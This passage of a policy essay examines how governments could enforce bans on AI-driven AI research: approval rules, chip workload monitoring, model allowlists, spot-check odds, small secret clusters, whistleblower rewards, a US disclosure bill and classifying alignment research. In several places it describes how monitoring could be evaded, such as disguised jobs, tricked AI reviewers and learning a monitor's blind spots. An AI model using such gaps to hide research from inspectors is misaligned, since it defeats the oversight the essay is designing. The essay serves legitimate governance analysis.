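The obvious fix is to copy the wording of section 5 into section 6. Courts would then have to decide what counts as meaningful control, and a regulator could help by specifying what evidence is needed to show it. The regulator could limit how many plans one person may approve in a day, require written reasons, and add flawed plans to the queue to see whether the approver rejects them. Airports test their staff similarly by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. If each approval had to take at least ten minutes, the number of qualified staff would also limit the pace of research. The draft rule set out earlier,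 which combines the two kinds of ban, borrows the UK test and needs the same fix.

A proposal from California is even less precise. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a law used that phrase, a single suggestion from an employee might exempt a project.

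### Watching the work or checking the model

Barnett describes two ways to monitor chips that run finished models. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or check that the chips run only approved models. These can be called workload monitoring and model approval.

Suppose inspectors visit the bank that uses a research-capable model to maintain its software. If they monitored workloads, they would see ordinary maintenance and leave the bank alone. If they instead checked models against an approved list, they would find that the bank's model was not on it and shut the model down, whatever it was doing.

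Suppose an AI company uses a small language model to grade training data for its next system. Inspectors enforcing a capability-based ban would check the model and approve it because it can't do research by itself. Inspectors enforcing an activity-based ban on using AI to improve AI would monitor the company's workloads and stop the grading.

The least intrusive kind of workload monitoring measures electricity use. Fist and colleagues explain that large training runs tend to draw more power than running a finished model, with sharp peaks when thousands of chips work in step. They consider it an open question whether power meters could still tell the two apart if a company tried to disguise one as the other.

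Even accurate monitoring of chips would only distinguish training from other computing. When a model completes code, writes training data or plans an experiment, its chips do the same kind of work as when it answers a customer. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper from MIRI, Scher (2026) expects that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be too complicated to enforce just by classifying what chips do.

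Inspectors would learn more by having software scan users' instructions to a model and the model's answers. Many AI companies already scan for forbidden requests, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Users might still disguise their requests, and a company would find it much harder to prove to outsiders that the software covers all its chips.

Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of a data centre's work and check that the results match what the company declared. Suppose they rerun 1% of all jobs, and a company has disguised forbidden research as something else. If the research consists of 500 jobs, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If it consists of ten jobs, the chance is about 90%. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to catch projects with many jobs than projects with only a few.

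For model approval, Scher favours a list of permitted models over a list of forbidden ones, because evaluators can't rule out that a model has research ability. Chips would then need a mechanism to verify which model they were running. The closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. A customer who trains an approved model a little further also produces new weights, so the regulator would have to check each customized version or forbid customization.

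Scher also suggests preventing developers from building models that can do AI research. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. These limits would be easier to check than every use of a model, but they would probably ruin the model as a programming tool.

### How ready the methods are

An earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), gives preliminary ratings of the readiness of the tools that governments would need.

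| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | No technological hurdles | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, protecting whistleblowers |
| Medium | Needs significant effort | Placing auditors in companies, monitoring researchers' work, defining which research to forbid |
| Low | Lacks even a working prototype | AI auditors, monitoring through software, controls built into chips |

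Governments could start finding chips and listening to whistleblowers straight away, but several tools for seeing what chips are doing barely existed in 2025. Controls on whole data centres also got a high rating, though that category includes both simple off switches and attempts to infer what the chips are doing from outside measurements. A year later, Fist and colleagues judged that none of the main technologies for verifying what chips do was mature. They report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the problem.

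Money is a smaller obstacle. Fist and colleagues say one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. Leading AI companies could easily afford that, but they would also have to let inspectors install the resulting systems.

A ban within one country might not need this equipment. Fist and colleagues think domestic enforcement may be feasible today through the threat of legal action. Police and courts can already demand documents and question employees. Rival countries can't rely on each other's courts, so an international ban agreed now would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres.

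### Small clusters

The biggest gap in either kind of monitoring is a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. The threshold was about 10^21 total operations, which eight chips could do in under four days at the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's treaty limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

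Such a group would still have trouble turning its ideas into a stronger model, because small experiments can mislead and some of the most important methods give their full benefit only at large scale. The group would therefore eventually want to use a large data centre, which inspectors would be watching. Scher recommends reviewing the code for training runs at these data centres to check that every important method was known before the ban. This would make the results of secret experiments much less useful, though it would not catch the experiments themselves.

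Today a secret project also needs skilled people. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview many of them, and any of them could report a secret project. Scher guesses that if governments made the research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

A model that can do research would remove much of this protection. On the earlier estimate, 16 chips could run 20 agents. With another eight for experiments, a secret laboratory would need 24 chips, which fit in three ordinary AI servers. It would also need hardly any staff, so few people could reveal it. An activity-based ban therefore becomes harder to enforce as models get better at research, even though it is not defined by what models can do. Barnett concludes that governments would have to monitor even small clusters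 once such models existed.

### Work inside known companies

Most AI research takes place at companies that governments already know about. At these companies, it is hard to tell which of many legitimate-looking projects break the rules.

Scher's 28 verification methods include several, besides resident inspectors, for detecting forbidden research. A company could register its research plans in advance, so that an employee who ran a forbidden experiment could not easily claim it was a mistake. Five or more employees from different departments could also regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way, though Scher says this would not stop a highly competent cheater.

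Scher expects automated checks to work best. An AI reviewer could read a company's code and experiment records and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to know that all the code had gone through the reviewer and that nobody had tricked it. They would also need to trust the reviewer, which might be closely related to the models it was checking.

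AI agents are easier to supervise than people in some ways. Companies can record every instruction an agent receives and every program it runs. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI also raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring employees. A company could still leave work out of the records, so employees would remain important witnesses.

Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The UK draft allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. If Britain adopted the American percentages, an employee who exposed a company with a turnover of $50 billion might receive $500 million or more. With rewards that large, few companies could count on everyone working on a forbidden project to keep it secret.

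Chip design is the easiest of the six uses to monitor from outside. Scher points out that designers depend on software from a few companies, such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and that only a handful of manufacturers can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could work with both the software companies and the manufacturers. They might see that a new chip was faster than the rules allowed, but they would need the designer's records to find out how much of the design work AI had done.

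### The Whitesides-Harrigan bill

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would collect some of the information that either ban needs. It would add conditions to agreements under which the government tests frontier models before release, but it would not ban anything. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, announced the bill in a press release on 29 August 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk.

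Under such an agreement, the developer would have to disclose on request how far it had used AI to build the model. That could include its internal measurements, an estimate of how much AI had done "without human review", and how it made the estimate. The government would also have to test whether the new model could do AI research autonomously, so the bill would produce evidence about both activity and capability.

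*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, says the bill would give federal evaluators authority to request this information. But the bill does not require any developer to sign a testing agreement, so a company could apparently refuse to share its figures. It also would not necessarily cover models used only internally, because the tests take place before release.

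"Human review" also differs from the prior approval that the UK draft requires. If an agent redesigns and runs an experiment overnight and an engineer checks the results in the morning, the developer could say that a person had reviewed the work, although nobody had approved the new design in advance. A company could therefore report a low figure in Washington for unreviewed work while regularly breaking the UK rule.

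A better report would separate approval before the work from review afterwards, and state how long each took and how often people changed something. Fist and colleagues recommend publishing how often people review or intervene in each type of task. They also want companies to compare how much computing they use for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people. They would leave this disclosure voluntary.

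### Telling alignment research from capabilities research

If a ban exempts alignment research, monitors must be able to recognise it. They could not identify it from electricity or memory use, because agents like those of Chen and colleagues could run the same kind of training experiment for alignment research as for improving a model's programming ability.

The code and experiment records are more revealing, because they show which tests the agents are trying to do well on. A test of whether a model lies under pressure looks quite different from a programming test. Checking these records would identify many projects correctly, but some goals belong to both safety and capabilities research. A model that invents fewer facts is safer, but it is also a better product and can do more work unsupervised. Training on people's ratings of answers began largely as an alignment method and then helped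 turn language models into popular chatbots.

Even a good monitor would produce many false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments a day and 100 of them are forbidden. A monitor that catches 90% of the forbidden experiments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise 585 alarms a day, 495 of them false. Inspectors could focus on projects with repeated alarms, since a serious effort to build a stronger model would involve many experiments. They would be more likely to miss a short project, or one whose staff had learned which experiments the monitor fails to detect.

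The monthly computing reports in Becker's California bill would separate safety work from work on advancing capabilities, according to The San Francisco Focal. Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out. A cap on computing limits what goes into research rather than how fast models improve, although CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to the bill's "speed limits".

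Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips for work that is clearly about safety, 20,000 for work that is clearly about capabilities, and 10,000 to make its models invent fewer facts. If it counts the work on invented facts as capabilities research, it reports using three times as much computing power for capabilities as for safety. If it counts that work as safety research, it reports using equal amounts. Evaluators could confirm the number of chips in either report, but they would need a rule from the state to decide which report was right.
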